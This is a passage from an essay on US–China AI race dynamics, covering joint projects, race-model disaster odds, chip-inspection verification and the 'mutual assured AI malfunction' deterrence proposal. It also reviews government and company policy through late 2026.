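Belfield considers a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable. Rivals share physics laboratories such as CERN because particle physics has little military value. Advanced AI has a great deal of military value, and the risk of theft from a joint project would be very high.

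The best argument for including rivals anyway comes from the race models, where two teams that merge have no rival left and so no competitive reason to cut safety. Armstrong and colleagues recommend joint projects partly for this reason. Katzke and Futerman mention proposals for a single international project and for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. But an international project would give enormous power to one organisation with no competitor, so the danger they describe within a single country could recur worldwide.

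In terms of the 2013 model, an alliance would increase the leader's advantage, while a fully international project would eliminate the race. A national project could raise or lower the chance of disaster. If it increased the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.6 but also raised enmity from 0.8 to 1, the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to 40%. If the frightened rival then started its own sprint and cut the advantage back to 0.2, the chance would rise to 80%, higher than before the project began.

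### Could an agreement survive a runway?

Levin and Maas expect promises like those made before a runway to fail. An agreement that controlled chips would be harder to break. Belfield proposes letting countries import advanced AI chips only if they accept international inspection of their largest training runs. Such controls could work because chip production is concentrated. Many steps have only one to three suppliers worldwide, whereas each item on the main list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Inspectors could also send coded questions to randomly chosen chips. A late response would suggest that the chip was busy with an undeclared training run.

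The scheme assumes that frontier AI will keep needing enormous amounts of computing in large data centres. If algorithms improve threefold a year, governments would have to cut the computing limit for training runs by two-thirds every year to hold capabilities steady. Belfield also expects that building the institutions may take years or decades. A sprint might last only 3.5 years, so governments that waited for a runway before starting to build them would almost certainly be too late.

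Threats might take effect faster than treaties. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, under which each power would sabotage any rival project that seemed about to gain a dangerous lead. Powers would start with covert sabotage and cyberattacks and use missile strikes only as a last resort. If every power believed the threat, none would have much reason to race.

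They think the idea deserves study but see serious problems with it. As AI projects become better protected against sabotage and hackers, missiles might be the only threat left. A government could also bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that a rival was training a dangerous system there. Algorithms would keep improving, so threats could delay AGI but probably not prevent it. The arrangement would be especially unstable during a runway, because every power would know that its rivals needed only a few more years.

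### What governments and companies have done

In December 2024, a month after the congressional commission called for a new Manhattan Project, Katzke and Futerman wrote that the proposal had not yet had much influence on policy, and that most American politicians wanted a general technological lead over China. Their description still fits the government's published programmes fairly well.

The White House says the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will win the race, set global standards and gain economic and security benefits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race has a clear finishing point, which is why people don't speak of a GDP race. By that definition, the White House is describing a competition for markets and influence rather than a race.

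The US government's measures look mostly like support for business and science, rather than a sprint to AGI. One order speeds up permits for data centres, which would help a sprint but would also help ordinary business. The Genesis Mission is a science programme. Another order promotes exports of American chips, models and standards to allies, whereas a government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power within a few years would have good reason to keep more of its best chips at home.

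The evidence that China is racing to build AGI is no stronger. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, found that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence on its investment and resources showed that it was doing so. Belfield reports that by September 2024 the Chinese government had regulated generative AI and committed to setting up an AI safety institute. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek also release open-weight models, which makes more sense if China is behind and wants others to adopt its technology than if it is trying to keep a decisive secret.

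Other Chinese policies are harder to interpret. The government has tried for decades to build its own supply chain for advanced chips, which is essential for a sprint but also useful to almost every modern industry. Katzke and Futerman note that China's recent nuclear build-up has cast some doubt on its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The build-up is relevant to how China might respond to an American sprint, but it is not evidence that China has begun its own.

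Levin and Maas treat government behaviour as one sign of a runway. The US government has not openly begun a sprint, but this is weaker evidence against a runway than it was in 2020, because American companies now spend so much that the government may see no need for its own project. The lack of an open sprint by the Chinese government is somewhat better evidence, because Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips, which would give a government that believed in a runway a stronger reason to step in. However, Chinese officials might believe in a runway and conclude that they could not get enough chips to use it.

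The leading companies have been inconsistent about cooperation. In 2024 Amodei called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". By 2026 he was arguing that developers should slow the pace of frontier AI, but Anthropic waits only two weeks before using a new model for capability research, much less than he recommends. A company that wanted everyone to slow down but doubted that its rivals would follow might well choose such a short wait. In a trust dilemma, a small public sacrifice can help to persuade others, but waiting two weeks is too minor a sacrifice to be strong evidence that a company is willing to slow down.

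Companies and governments also took some first steps towards cooperation in September 2026, when leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House and the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI. Companies would probably stop following a voluntary accord once their incentives changed in the way Levin and Maas describe. The dialogue could matter more, since countries in a trust dilemma need some way to reassure each other, but without inspections, neither side has much reason to believe the other.

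On 4 October the White House formed a Super Intelligence Force and gave it 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to report. The force could recommend stronger safety rules, faster construction or both. If it proposed pooling the companies' chips in a secret government project, China would have good reason to think that the United States had changed its mind and now believed a runway existed, whether or not one did.
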